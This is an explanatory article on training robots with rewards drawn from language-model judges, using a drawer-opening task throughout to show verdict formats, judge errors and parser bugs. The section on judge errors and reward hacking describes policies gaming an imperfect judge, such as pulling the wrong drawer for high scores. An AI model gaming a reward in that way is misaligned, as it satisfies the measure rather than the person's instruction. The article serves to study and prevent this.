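# Using a language model's verdicts as rewards for robots: conversion, errors and reward hacking

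## What it means to train a robot on a language model's verdicts

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A machine acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores. For robots, the score has usually come from a formula an engineer wrote for the task or from a person watching the robot. Since 2023, some researchers have used a language model to produce the score instead. They give the model a description or a video of what the robot did, ask whether the robot did well, and convert the written answer into a number. The language model is the judge, and its written answer is the verdict. A judge that takes images or video as well as text is a vision-language model (VLM).

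### Policy, attempt and reward

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies learned rewards using a task in which a robot arm in front of a cabinet is told to "open the middle drawer". The task counts as done when the drawer is open by at least 54 mm.

At each step, the arm's controller receives an observation, such as a camera image, and outputs an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. The policy is the rule that picks the action. In practice it is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. An attempt is one run of the policy at the task, from start to end (also called a rollout, episode, execution or trajectory). The reward is a number that scores the behaviour, either after every step or once at the end of the attempt.

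Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, give the standard expression, which written out is

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over the attempts that the policy produces, and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The expression contains nothing specific to drawers, so everything the engineer wants from the arm has to enter the training through r.

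### Why the reward is hard to write by hand

The obvious reward for the drawer is 1 if it ends up open by 54 mm and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reward sparse because an untrained policy almost never opens a drawer, so nearly every attempt earns 0. An attempt that nearly succeeds earns the same as one that fails completely. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), adds that a reward given only at the end cannot show whether a given action moved the task forward, changed nothing or undid earlier progress.

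Engineers write dense rewards to give a robot credit for partial progress. *Abstract-to-Executable Trajectory Translation for One-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) describes a three-stage reward for opening a drawer in ManiSkill, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. At first, the arm gets more reward the closer its gripper is to the handle. Once the gripper is close enough, the arm gets more reward the further the drawer opens. When the drawer is open enough, the arm loses reward for moving, so that it learns to hold still.

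A robot can open a drawer badly in many ways. The drawer reward in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) penalizes letting go of the handle too early, opening the drawer too fast and letting it close again. In *HANDFUL* (2026), a robot hand has to pull a drawer while some of its fingers keep hold of a block, and the reward is a weighted sum of seven terms. Four of them reward progress in opening the drawer (weight 15), the fingers' closeness to the handle (5), the grip on the block (5) and the palm's closeness to the handle (1). The other three penalize collisions, fast joint movement and pressure on the block from the wrong fingers. Some of these terms can conflict, so once the drawer starts to move, the program sets the palm term to its maximum regardless of what the palm is doing, and later it does the same for the fingers.

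People choose those weights and thresholds mostly by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% reported that they had designed their latest reward this way. They also asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it should spend as much time as possible fed. Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. Booth and colleagues attribute part of this to the experts' tendency to grade each situation by how good it looked, whereas the algorithm adds up the grades over time. If the agent gets as much reward for not being thirsty as for being fed, its best policy is to stand at the water and drink. Similarly, if the robot arm gets too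 much reward per step for touching the drawer handle, its best policy is to hold the handle of the closed drawer until time runs out.

Rewards are harder to compute for real robots. The formulas for the simulated drawers use the drawer's position and the gripper's distance, which the simulator provides. In a real kitchen, these measurements aren't available unless someone fits sensors to the furniture. According to Lee and colleagues, reinforcement learning on real robots has therefore relied on people who label attempts by hand, or on brittle formulas that need long tuning. A model that can judge from a video whether the drawer is open would replace both.

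### Four stages from behaviour to training

Training on verdicts takes four stages, which in the drawer example look like this:

1. Describe the behaviour. A program writes a text ("the gripper closed on the middle handle; the middle drawer moved 60 mm"), or a camera supplies frames of the attempt.
2. Ask the judge. A prompt combines the description with the instruction and a question, such as "Did the robot open the middle drawer? Answer yes or no."
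3. Parse the answer. A second program, the parser, finds the label in the judge's text and converts it, for example "yes" to 1 and "no" to 0.
4. Train on the number. The learning algorithm uses it as the reward and adjusts the policy.

Each stage can fail on its own. If the text in stage 1 leaves out which drawer moved, no judge can recover that fact. If the parser checks only for the word "yes", it will give full reward to "yes, the gripper touched the handle, but the drawer stayed shut". The algorithm in stage 4 receives only the number, so it cannot distinguish a correct 1 from a mistaken one.

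Some systems skip the text in stage 3 and read off the probability that the model assigns to an answer such as "true". That probability still counts as a verdict, because the model is answering a question. Two related methods work differently. The first is image-text similarity, which *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023) used to train a simulated humanoid to kneel. The model CLIP turns a camera image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" into two lists of numbers, and the reward is how closely the lists match. In the second method, a language model writes the reward function as code before an attempt is scored. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions that beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

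### Judge errors and reward hacking

A judge can make two kinds of error. It can label a failure as a success (a false positive), for example by answering "yes" when the middle drawer is still shut, or label a success as a failure (a false negative).

Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics, scored a failed attempt too high and a successful one too low when it judged a robot opening a real drawer. The task was "pull the drawer out", and the model scored each attempt from 1 to 5. In one attempt, the gripper ended up to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave it a 5. When asked to describe the video, the same model described fingers closing around the handle and pulling backwards, neither of which the video clearly shows. In another attempt, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave it a 2. Its description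 of that video ended with the gripper in front of the handle, ready to grasp. Lee and colleagues suspect that, in the first case, the model inferred a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. In the second, it seems to have failed to track what happened late in the video.

A false positive rewards a failure, so the policy repeats it, while a false negative withholds reward from a success and slows learning. Even a low rate of false positives matters a good deal early in training, because most attempts fail. Suppose 2 attempts in 100 succeed, and the judge marks both as successes, along with 5% of the failures. About 5 of the 7 rewarded attempts are then failures.

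Reward hacking occurs when a policy learns, over many verdicts, to raise its reward through behaviour that does not meet the standard the reward was meant to express. In the cabinet that Luo and colleagues use, the upper drawer is already partly open, and Robometer, a model that scores robot videos, can score pulling the upper drawer as highly as opening the middle one. A policy that learns to pull the upper drawer more often, a wrong-object failure, raises its reward without doing what the person asked. This requires no intention to cheat, because the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent whether or not it follows the instruction.

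Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave a stricter definition of reward hacking, the first formal one, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They define it as occurring when optimising an imperfect proxy, the reward used in training, leads to poor performance on the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that if the policy may be any rule at all, including rules that choose at random, two genuinely different rewards can meet this condition only when one of them is constant. A constant reward is useless for training, so a useful but imperfect judge is always hackable in principle. How often a real policy finds the hack is an empirical question.

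*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking if it earns less true reward after training than the policy it started from. This can be measured, but it can miss some cases. Suppose a policy opens the middle drawer in 20 attempts out of 100 before training and in 30 afterwards, but has also learned to pull the upper drawer in many of the other attempts. If the true reward counts only opening the middle drawer, the policy has improved, so under this definition it has not hacked the reward. The broader definition does catch this case, but somebody has to state the standard in enough detail to recognise behaviour that falls short of it.

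### The 2023 experiments that introduced the method

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, introduced the idea of prompting a language model to act as the reward function. They were interested in goals that people can recognise but can hardly write as a formula. In one of their examples, an agent negotiates a salary for its user, who may want it to be "versatile" or "stubborn".

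The procedure has the same four stages. A hand-written program f turns the agent's behaviour into text. The prompt combines that text with a description of the task, the user's goal (given as a few examples or a short description) and a question asking whether the behaviour meets the goal. GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, answers the question. A hand-written parser g maps the answer to 0 or 1. In two of the three tasks, the examples in the prompt were labelled "Yes" or "No", so GPT-3 usually replied the same way and g only had to search for those words. In the rare cases when neither appeared, the researchers left the attempt out of the training. In the third task, the answers varied too much for a program to parse, so the researchers parsed them by hand.

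The third task was a set of matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each pick one of two actions. Without any examples, GPT-3 had to identify which of the four outcomes satisfied a known concept such as equality or the greatest total welfare. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. The agent had to learn which offers a particular user would reject, such as those below 30% of the money. The longest task was a negotiation over books, hats and balls, in which the agent had to bargain in a given style.

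Kwon and colleagues wrote a ground-truth reward for every goal and used it to measure two accuracies. Labelling accuracy is the share of GPT-3's rewards during training that match the ground truth. Agent accuracy is how often the trained agent behaves correctly by the same standard. The baseline was a small network trained on the examples from the prompt, except in the matrix games, where it was GPT-3 prompted without any mention of the goal.

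| Task | Labels: baseline | Labels: GPT-3 | Agent: baseline | Agent: GPT-3 | Agent: true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultimatum Game | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Negotiation | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 35% over the baseline, which matches the mean difference in agent accuracy in percentage points. This is a large gain, but over a weak baseline. With ten examples of the Ultimatum Game, the small network labelled about as well as GPT-3. With one example, the network fell behind, while GPT-3 stayed accurate as long as the example came with a short explanation. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy dropped by about 32 points and the agent's accuracy by about 29. In the negotiation task, the network needed hundreds more labelled examples to catch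 up. So GPT-3 mainly saved the user labelling effort, and much of that saving depended on a sentence or two about why the example was good or bad.

The agents' accuracy also differed from the accuracy of the labels they were trained on. In the matrix games the agents did better than their labels, because several outcomes can be right and an agent needs to learn only one of them. In the "versatile" style of negotiation, the agent trained on the small network's labels did worse. The network labelled 96% of negotiations as not versatile. Since about 70% really were not, its labelling accuracy looked similar to GPT-3's, but it gave so little reward that the agent did not learn the style.

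To test goals that have no formula, Kwon and colleagues ran a pilot study in which ten people each picked a negotiating style and labelled three examples of it. The participants rated the resulting agents 3.72 out of 5 for fit with their chosen style, compared with 1.56 for agents trained on the reversed labels.

None of these tasks involved a robot, and I would not use the accuracies to predict how well one would do. The settings suited a judge that reads text unusually well. A split of money or a list of offers is already symbolic, so f only had to print it. In the two simpler games, the agent chose between two or four actions and the researchers had collected GPT-3's answers in advance, so the agent had little chance to find behaviour that the judge would misread. Kwon and colleagues suggested models that take images as a next step, and systems such as Lafite-RL later brought written verdicts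 to robot arms. For the drawer, f must establish which drawer moved, and how far, before any judge can answer.

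## Deciding what the judge sees and how it must answer

Before training starts, an engineer who wants a judge for the drawer task has to choose what record of the attempt the judge sees and how it must answer. The record can be a list of coordinates, short messages about events, one image or a series of video frames. The form of the answer matters because "good move", "yes", "3 out of 5", "50%" and "the first image is better" turn into very different numbers. The two choices depend on each other. For example, a judge that sees only a picture of the final scene can tell whether the drawer is open but not whether the last movement helped.

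### Coordinates written out as text

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a program can print those positions for a language model that reads only text. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses this method in Lafite-RL, a system in which a language model grades a simulated robot arm while it practises. The program lists the coordinates of the gripper and the objects, whether the gripper is open or closed, and whether it has detected or grasped something. The text also describes the movement from one state to the next, so the judge can infer what changed.

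Coordinates such as "middle drawer: 27 mm" show precisely which drawer moved and how far, which a small or blurry picture may not. But the judge has no information about quantities that the program leaves out. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their text omits the gripper's angles and velocities, so their judge could not distinguish a gripper lined up with a handle from one twisted sideways at the same spot.

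Some objects can't be described by a short list of coordinates. In *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a real robot to help dress a person's upper body. They showed their judge images because cloth deforms in too many ways for a compact description, and because they considered it hard to locate even a few hand-picked points on a garment reliably with sensors.

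### Messages about events

A caption describes an event without giving positions. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used captions already present in NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a dungeon. The game displays a short message on about 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" The judge, Llama 2, read only these messages, so it did not need to understand the map or the controls. It had also learned a good deal about the game from its training text.

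A judge that sees only messages misses everything that happens without one. When Klissarov and colleagues drew pairs of messages at random, roughly 5% to 10% of the pairs were identical, in some cases because both messages were empty. A message can also be too vague for the task, as when "the drawer opens" doesn't specify which drawer. The wording can sway the judge as well, and Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages. A real drawer produces no message when it opens, so an engineer would have to build a detector that writes the caption, which brings back much of the work that the judge was supposed to save.

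### Images and video frames

A vision-language model can look at the drawer directly. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave their judge single images and restricted the method to tasks whose success is visible in those images. In the tasks with a simulated arm, they also made the arm transparent to focus the judge on the object. Such an image shows how far the drawer is open, but not whether it is moving in or out, or whether the robot pulled the handle or knocked the cabinet. With the arm transparent, the judge also cannot see whether the gripper still holds the handle.

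The camera's position matters too. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used a judge's progress estimates to train a real two-armed robot on seven tasks. On the drawer task, the policy succeeded in 4 of 10 trials when trained with the estimates and 6 of 10 when trained without them. They attribute this to the overhead camera, which showed the drawer in too little detail to distinguish stages of progress. Ten trials are too few to establish that the estimates did harm.

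Giving the judge several frames restores some of the motion but takes longer to process. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the first, middle and last frames of each short segment of an attempt. They found that one frame represented the behaviour too coarsely and 30 took too long to process. Even with three, 10,000 comparisons took about ten hours. Judges of whole attempts usually receive more frames. *VLAW* (2026) uses 16, and *RoboJev* (2026), an openly released judge, takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera plus the last image from every other camera. The images from the other cameras help when the arm blocks the main view at the end.

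The judge doesn't see what happens between frames. Ten frames spaced evenly from the start to the finish of a 30-second attempt are more than three seconds apart. In that time, a gripper can slip off the handle and grab it again, or bump a glass. The last frame may still show the drawer's final position, so sparse sampling makes verdicts on the outcome less unreliable than verdicts on how the robot acted during the attempt.

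### A verdict on each step

Lafite-RL asks for a verdict during the attempt, once every four steps. Each query goes through the following sequence:

1. A program describes the latest movement in coordinates.
2. The first prompt gives the judge the task and this description, and asks it to request the distances it needs. It may use only one function, distance(objectA, objectB).
3. The system computes those distances, so the judge does not have to do the geometry.
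4. The second prompt repeats the description, adds the distances and asks for an evaluation. The judge must work out which phase the task is in, such as approaching, grasping or lifting, because a movement that helps in one phase can hurt in another. It must then answer "good move" or "bad move" and explain why.
5. The parser looks for those keywords. "Good move" becomes +1 and "bad move" becomes −1. If it finds neither, the judge's contribution is 0.

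The system adds this number to the reward from the environment:

r = r_env + r_llm

Chu and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks from RLBench, a benchmark for robot arms. The environment gives a reward only when the robot reaches the goal, and they set that reward to 100. An attempt lasts at most 100 steps and contains at most 25 verdicts, which total between −25 and +25 if each counts once. The verdicts could therefore guide the arm toward the goal, but they could not add up to as much as the reward for reaching it.

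The judge was Vicuna-13B, a small open language model. The policy received images from three cameras but never the judge's text. After training, it ran without the judge. The table gives success rates over 100 test attempts.

| Task | With the judge | Environment reward only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push buttons | 70.3% | 41.6% |
| Take an umbrella out of its stand | 68.7% | 26.1% |

By the end of training, attempts with the judge took about 50 steps on average, compared with about 80 for the baseline.

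These are large gains for a weak model, but the baseline got no guidance on the way to the goal. A hand-written reward for reducing the distance to the button might have helped as much, and the simulator already supplied distances to the judge. The experiment shows that frequent verdicts can speed up learning when a true success signal is also present, but not how much of the gain came from the language model's judgement or whether the arm would have learned from the verdicts alone.

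### A yes or no for the whole attempt

The most common alternative is to wait until the attempt ends and ask whether it succeeded. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) gave GPT-4o sampled video frames and the task description, asked whether the robot had completed the task, and used the answers to estimate how often a policy succeeds. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of question for training. Its judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, receives a shortened video and the instruction, and its answer becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Asking one question per attempt keeps compute low, but the policy gets no credit for partial progress.

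The question also needs a definition of success. *RoboJev* counts an attempt as successful only if the instructed task is complete when the attempt ends. A dropped object, a wrong placement, an unfinished attempt and a different task all count as failures. Under this rule, a robot told to open the lower drawer fails if it opens that drawer only halfway, opens the upper drawer instead, or opens the lower drawer and then lets it slide shut.

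Without such guidance, judges tend to answer "yes" too early. Gumbsch and colleagues found that vision-language models often declared a pick-and-place task complete while the robot was still picking up the object. *VLAW* also reports that direct yes-or-no answers were too optimistic, so it accepts a "yes" only when the model gives it a high probability. That probability does not measure progress, a point *RoboJev* makes about its own output. If the question is whether a drawer is open, a value of 0.5 means that the judge rates yes and no as equally likely, not that the drawer is half open.

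### A score from 1 to 5

A score lets the judge give partial credit. Lee and colleagues trained the RoboReward vision-language models to watch a video of a robot's whole attempt and give one score from 1 to 5 for progress on the task.

They chose this scale after comparing three kinds of reward in Robomimic, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. The simulator labelled recorded attempts in three ways: success or failure, progress on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and the same progress sorted into five levels. For each kind of label, they trained a vision-language model to predict it from video, then used the predictions as rewards to improve a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. The policy learned almost as fast with either progress score as with the simulator's true success signal, but much more slowly with the learned success-or-failure verdict.

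The true signal in this comparison was also a 1 or a 0, so a lack of partial credit can't be the whole explanation. The problem arose when a model had to predict that signal. One plausible reason is that mistakes near the boundary produce larger errors in a binary reward. A judge that mistakes a near miss for a success is wrong by the full range, whereas one that gives a 5 instead of a 4 is wrong by a quarter of the range.

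The continuous score worked about as well as the five levels. Lee and colleagues chose the levels because people can apply them more consistently when labeling videos. They also had to produce examples of partial success, since most recorded robot attempts succeed. They cut successful videos short, before the robot finished, and paired other videos with instructions the robot had not carried out or had only nearly carried out. For example, a video of the upper drawer opening can become a failed attempt when paired with an instruction to open the middle one.

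### A completion percentage for each frame

Generative Value Learning (GVL), the method of Ma and colleagues, has the model estimate how complete the task is, as a percentage, in every frame, which shows where in the attempt the robot made progress. If the model is simply shown the video and asked for these percentages, they tend to rise steadily from start to finish whatever the robot does. Ma and colleagues suspect that models trained on ordered video learn to rely on the order itself.

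GVL therefore shuffles the frames. It takes 30 from each video and tells the model that they are in random order. It keeps only the first frame in place and tells the model that this frame shows 0% completion. Without that frame, the direction of time could be ambiguous, because the shuffled frames of a drawer opening look the same as those of a drawer closing. For each of the other frames, the model writes a short description and then a completion percentage from 0 to 100. It can refer to all the frames and its own earlier answers, which helps keep the percentages consistent. A program then puts the percentages back in chronological order.

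To test the method without labelling progress by hand, Ma and colleagues used videos of competent demonstrations, in which later frames should show more progress. They measured the rank correlation between the percentages and the true order of the frames, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly and −1 when they are reversed. On data from the RT-1 robot, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.74 with GVL. When it rated each frame separately, the correlation was −0.08, so the percentages were no use for ordering the frames.

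Shuffling the frames also made the model's ratings depend on the instruction. Ma and colleagues paired videos of 13 two-armed tasks with each of the 13 task descriptions. With shuffled frames, the correlation was highest for the correct description in 9 tasks, and the model often refused to rate a video that did not match its description. With frames in the normal order, the correlation was high whatever the description. A judge shown frames in order would therefore report steady progress on opening the middle drawer while the robot opened the upper one.

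The method is weaker on difficult tasks. Across 250 two-armed tasks, including folding a dress and removing gears, the median correlation was 0.12. It rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one rated demonstration of the same task.

Rank correlation tests the order of the judge's ratings and ignores their level. A judge that rated the frames of a perfect demonstration 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 30% would score 1, even though it rated the finished task only 30% complete. For a competent demonstration, Ma and colleagues define progress as the share of the total time that has passed. If the arm spends the first half of that time reaching for a drawer's handle and the second half pulling at a constant speed, the task is 75% complete by that definition when the drawer is half open, but only 50% complete by the distance the drawer has moved.

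### A preference between two observations

All the judges so far assess one attempt at a time. Another option is to show the judge two observations and ask which is better. The answer doesn't give either observation a reward, so systems that use this method train a second, smaller network, the reward model, on many such answers.

RL-VLM-F starts with an untrained policy and an untrained reward model. The system stores images as the policy acts. Every so often, it draws random pairs of these images and queries the judge twice about each pair. In the first query, the judge writes free text describing the images and comparing how well each achieves the goal. In the second, it receives its own analysis and reduces it to a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if it sees no difference. The system discards pairs labelled −1 and trains the reward model on the rest.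 It then recalculates the rewards for all the stored experience, and the policy continues to learn from them. When Wang and colleagues asked for the label directly, without the analysis, success was lower on three of the four tasks they tried.

They also built a version in which the judge gave each image a score from 0 to 1. Preferences led to better policies than scores did on all seven tasks, which included opening a drawer, folding cloth and balancing a pole. On six of the seven, the judge's preferences matched or beat preferences computed from the benchmark's own reward. On the drawer task, for example, most of the judge's scores during training were 0. The reward model probably learned to keep its average error low by predicting 0 for everything, which would leave the policy nothing to learn from.

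Venkataraman and colleagues applied the same questions to recorded data and found that the benefit of the labels depended on the recordings. With recordings of a simulated arm moving at random, the labels produced a policy that opened the drawer 91% of the time, compared with 99% for the true reward and 19% for a constant reward at every step. With recordings of a partly trained policy, the labels gave 85% and the constant reward 84%. The judge added almost nothing in that case because the data already contained enough good behaviour.

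Motif prompts its judge, Llama 2, to recall the goal of NetHack, analyse two messages from the game and choose 1, 2 or none. In one example, the judge chose a message about an upward staircase and an orcish helmet over one that reported only solid stone. Its explanation was that a staircase offers a way deeper into the dungeon. That is wrong for an upward staircase, but the preference is still sensible, and the reward model learns only from the preference.

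Klissarov and colleagues collected answers for about 500,000 pairs of game observations and trained the reward model before the agent started to play. An agent trained only on this reward scored higher than one trained on the game score itself, though combining the two rewards led to some misaligned behaviour.

### From preferences to a reward

RL-VLM-F and Motif both turn preferences into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. The reward model gives each observation a number r. The formula converts the difference between two such numbers into the probability that the judge prefers A to B:

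P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as r(A) rises above r(B). To compare segments with several frames, one adds up the rewards of the frames in each segment first. Training then minimizes the loss

L = −log P(preferred over other)

averaged over all the pairs. The loss is large when the reward model considered the judge's choice unlikely.

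Suppose image A shows the middle drawer half open and image B shows it closed. The untrained reward model gives A a reward of 0.20 and B a reward of 0.50. It therefore predicts that the judge will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.30)) = 0.43. The judge prefers A, so the loss is −ln(0.43), or about 0.85. To reduce it, training raises A's reward and lowers B's, each in proportion to 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. If we adjust the two rewards directly with a step size of 1, they become 0.77 and −0.07. The predicted probability rises to 0.70 and the loss falls to 0.36. A real system adjusts the network's weights instead, so the rewards of similar images also change.

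RL-VLM-F discards ties, but Motif trains on them. For a tie, Motif's loss is the average of the losses for the two possible choices, which is smallest when both observations have the same reward. Two equally uninformative messages therefore end up with similar rewards.

### What comparisons gain and what they lose

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common argument for comparisons: people often find it easier to say which of two behaviours is better than to score either one. The same may also be true of a language model, because a judge that scores images in separate queries has to apply the same standard each time, whereas one that compares them has both in front of it. A judge that is too strict with everything gives scores that are all too low, but its preferences may still be right.

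The advantage shrinks when the two observations are alike. Wang and colleagues found that their judge made more mistakes, and more often gave a verdict of no difference, when two images showed similar progress. Early in training, most images of the drawer task show a closed drawer, so many pairs are hard to judge. Each comparison also provides little information, and a system needs thousands of them.

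Comparisons do not always beat scores. The 0-to-1 scores that failed on the drawer task came from Gemini Pro, a general-purpose model that Wang and colleagues had not trained to score. Lee and colleagues got good results from five-level scores after they trained the judge to give them. The system in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) learned from ratings to open a real drawer. Policies trained on the same task by imitating demonstrations or with a sparse reward failed to position the gripper correctly.

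Preferences also do not define an absolute level of success. If we add 10 to both rewards in the example, they become 10.77 and 9.93, but the difference and the predicted probability stay the same, so the judge's answers cannot determine where zero lies or which reward means "done". If the robot has never opened the drawer, the reward model can still rank its failures, and the best failure gets the highest reward. An engineer who needs a cut-off has to choose one. Klissarov and colleagues, for example, set all rewards below a threshold to zero. They also reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same game, so that the agent would not keep returning to one event.

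### One half-opened drawer, five numbers

Suppose the middle drawer has to open by 54 mm and the attempt ends with it at 27 mm. The last movement that the judge evaluated took the drawer from 20 mm to 27 mm. The table shows what each form of verdict would produce if the judge made no mistakes, the five levels of the score were equally wide and the percentage referred to distance. The preference compares the final image with one of a closed drawer and uses the fitted rewards from the example above.

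| Form of verdict | The judge's answer | Number used in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict on a step | "Good move" | +1 for that step |
| Yes or no for the attempt | "No" | 0 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | "3" | 3 |
| Percentage for each frame | "50%" for the last frame | 50, or 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Preference between two images | "0" (the first image is better) | 0.77, against −0.07 for the closed drawer; only the difference of 0.84 has a meaning |

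## Turning the written verdict into a number

A judge may answer, "The drawer is only half open, so I would give this attempt a 3." The learning algorithm needs only the 3, so a parser has to extract it from this answer and from thousands of others that nobody reads. Whoever writes the parser decides which text counts as a verdict and what reward the robot gets when the parser finds none. Either decision can change what the policy learns, even if the judge is always right.

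Most measurements of parser errors come from judges that grade text, such as chatbot replies or answers to maths questions. There is less data for robots. Chu and colleagues, for example, do not report how many answers Lafite-RL's parser could not read.

### How a parser finds the verdict

The simplest parser searches for keywords, as Lafite-RL does with "good move" and "bad move". Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) used a stricter version in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. They described people who had helped or refused to help someone, and asked 21 language models whether each person was "good" or "bad". Their parser looks only at the first paragraph of the answer. It returns 1 if it finds "good" without "bad", 0 if it finds only "bad", and 0.5 for "neutral". Any other answer is invalid.

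Keywords are safer if they rarely occur in ordinary prose. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge*, a tutorial for software that trains language models, has the judge write COMPLIED or REFUSED inside double square brackets.

A regular expression describes a pattern of characters, such as the word "score" followed by a colon and a whole number. Klissarov and colleagues used one to find Llama 2's choice between two game messages.

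A cascade tries several patterns in order of reliability. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 small language models as judges of whether a student had answered a question correctly. Their parser looks for "correct" or "incorrect" in six places and stops at the first level that matches:

1. inside a LaTeX box, the format that the longer prompt requests;
2. in bold type;
3. after a phrase such as "verdict:" or "my judgement:";
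4. at the start of the answer, which suits one-word replies;
5. in a sentence such as "the solution is ...";
6. anywhere in the text, taking whichever word occurs last.

If one level matches several times, the last match counts, on the assumption that the judge's last statement is its final verdict. If no level matches, the verdict is "Undefined".

When the judges could reason at length, 13 of the 16 gave a readable verdict more than 99% of the time, and the worst, Qwen3-0.6B, did so 95% of the time. These rates are high partly because the parser's sixth level accepts any answer that contains either word. They also don't measure accuracy. LLaMA-3.2-1B, limited to ten tokens (words or parts of words), gave a readable verdict 94% of the time but a correct one 43% of the time.

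The parser in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in several languages, is stricter. It rejects ambiguous or conflicting verdicts and never infers a verdict from free text. The benchmark also separately reports how many answers follow the requested format exactly and how many verdicts are valid in any format. A large gap between these two rates means that the results depend heavily on how strict the parser is.

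JSON is a text format that gives each value a name, so a program can look up the field "answer" without searching the model's explanation. *D&A* (2026), which uses vision-language models to reward robots, prompts the model for a JSON object with a description of any failure, feedback for the robot, a description of the completed task and a list giving the progress percentage for each frame.

Models do not always follow the requested format. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tried four formats on 37 models, using 15 items. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put a verdict in double brackets or included a valid JSON object somewhere in the answer. Few consistently returned only JSON, and asking for the verdict at the end gave inconsistent results. Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets and put stray spaces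 inside field names and verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber made their parser more tolerant to keep that model in the study, but they dropped seven others, mostly very small ones, that fell below a minimum of 90% valid JSON.

An engineer who trains the judge can also teach it the output format. The robot reward model in *DenseReward* (2026) learned to output a single number with three decimal places, and its prompt forbids any explanation.

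Constrained decoding enforces the format while the model writes. The engineer supplies a schema listing the fields and their allowed values, and the software blocks any token that would violate the schema. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) compared language models as judges of chatbot answers and required an explanation followed by a verdict of "A", "B" or "tie". The Claude models had to return the same fields through a forced tool call. For every judge on every benchmark, at least 99.8% of the verdicts were valid.

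*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes judges that returned valid JSON with nothing in it, which is harder to notice than broken JSON. A schema that permits only "yes" and "no" prevents empty verdicts, but it also forces a judge that can't see the drawer to pick one. The parse-failure rate then falls to zero because the judge guesses in unclear cases. Ayyagari also cites earlier evidence that format restrictions can change how a model reasons, so an engineer should measure the judge's accuracy again after adding a schema.

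### A label inside another word

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studied whether small language models give up correct answers when a user objects. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each reply CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. In the first judged run, the parser counted 190 correct replies, 0 incorrect, 10 retracted and 0 unclear.

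The parser originally checked whether the verdict contained the string "CORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" also contains that string, the parser recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. Aamir and Bin Adil noticed the error because the counts were impossible. They had read transcripts in which the model settled on a wrong answer, and the same run gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 100% accuracy on trivia questions before any objection. They fixed the parser by matching whole words and testing for INCORRECT first.

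Logging parse failures would not have revealed this bug, because the parser found a label in all 200 verdicts. The same mistake is easy to make with a robot. "Unsuccessful" contains "successful", "incomplete" contains "complete", and a search for "no" matches "knob" in "Yes, the knob turned". If the drawer judge had to answer "successful" or "unsuccessful", this bug would give every attempt the full reward, and the policy would learn nothing because the reward never changed.

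### Negation and answers with both labels

Matching whole words does not help with negation. If the judge's verdict were "This is not a good move," a parser that searches only for the two phrases would find "good move" and give +1 to a step that the judge rejected. The sixth level of the cascade has the same weakness, because it would read "this is not correct" as "correct".

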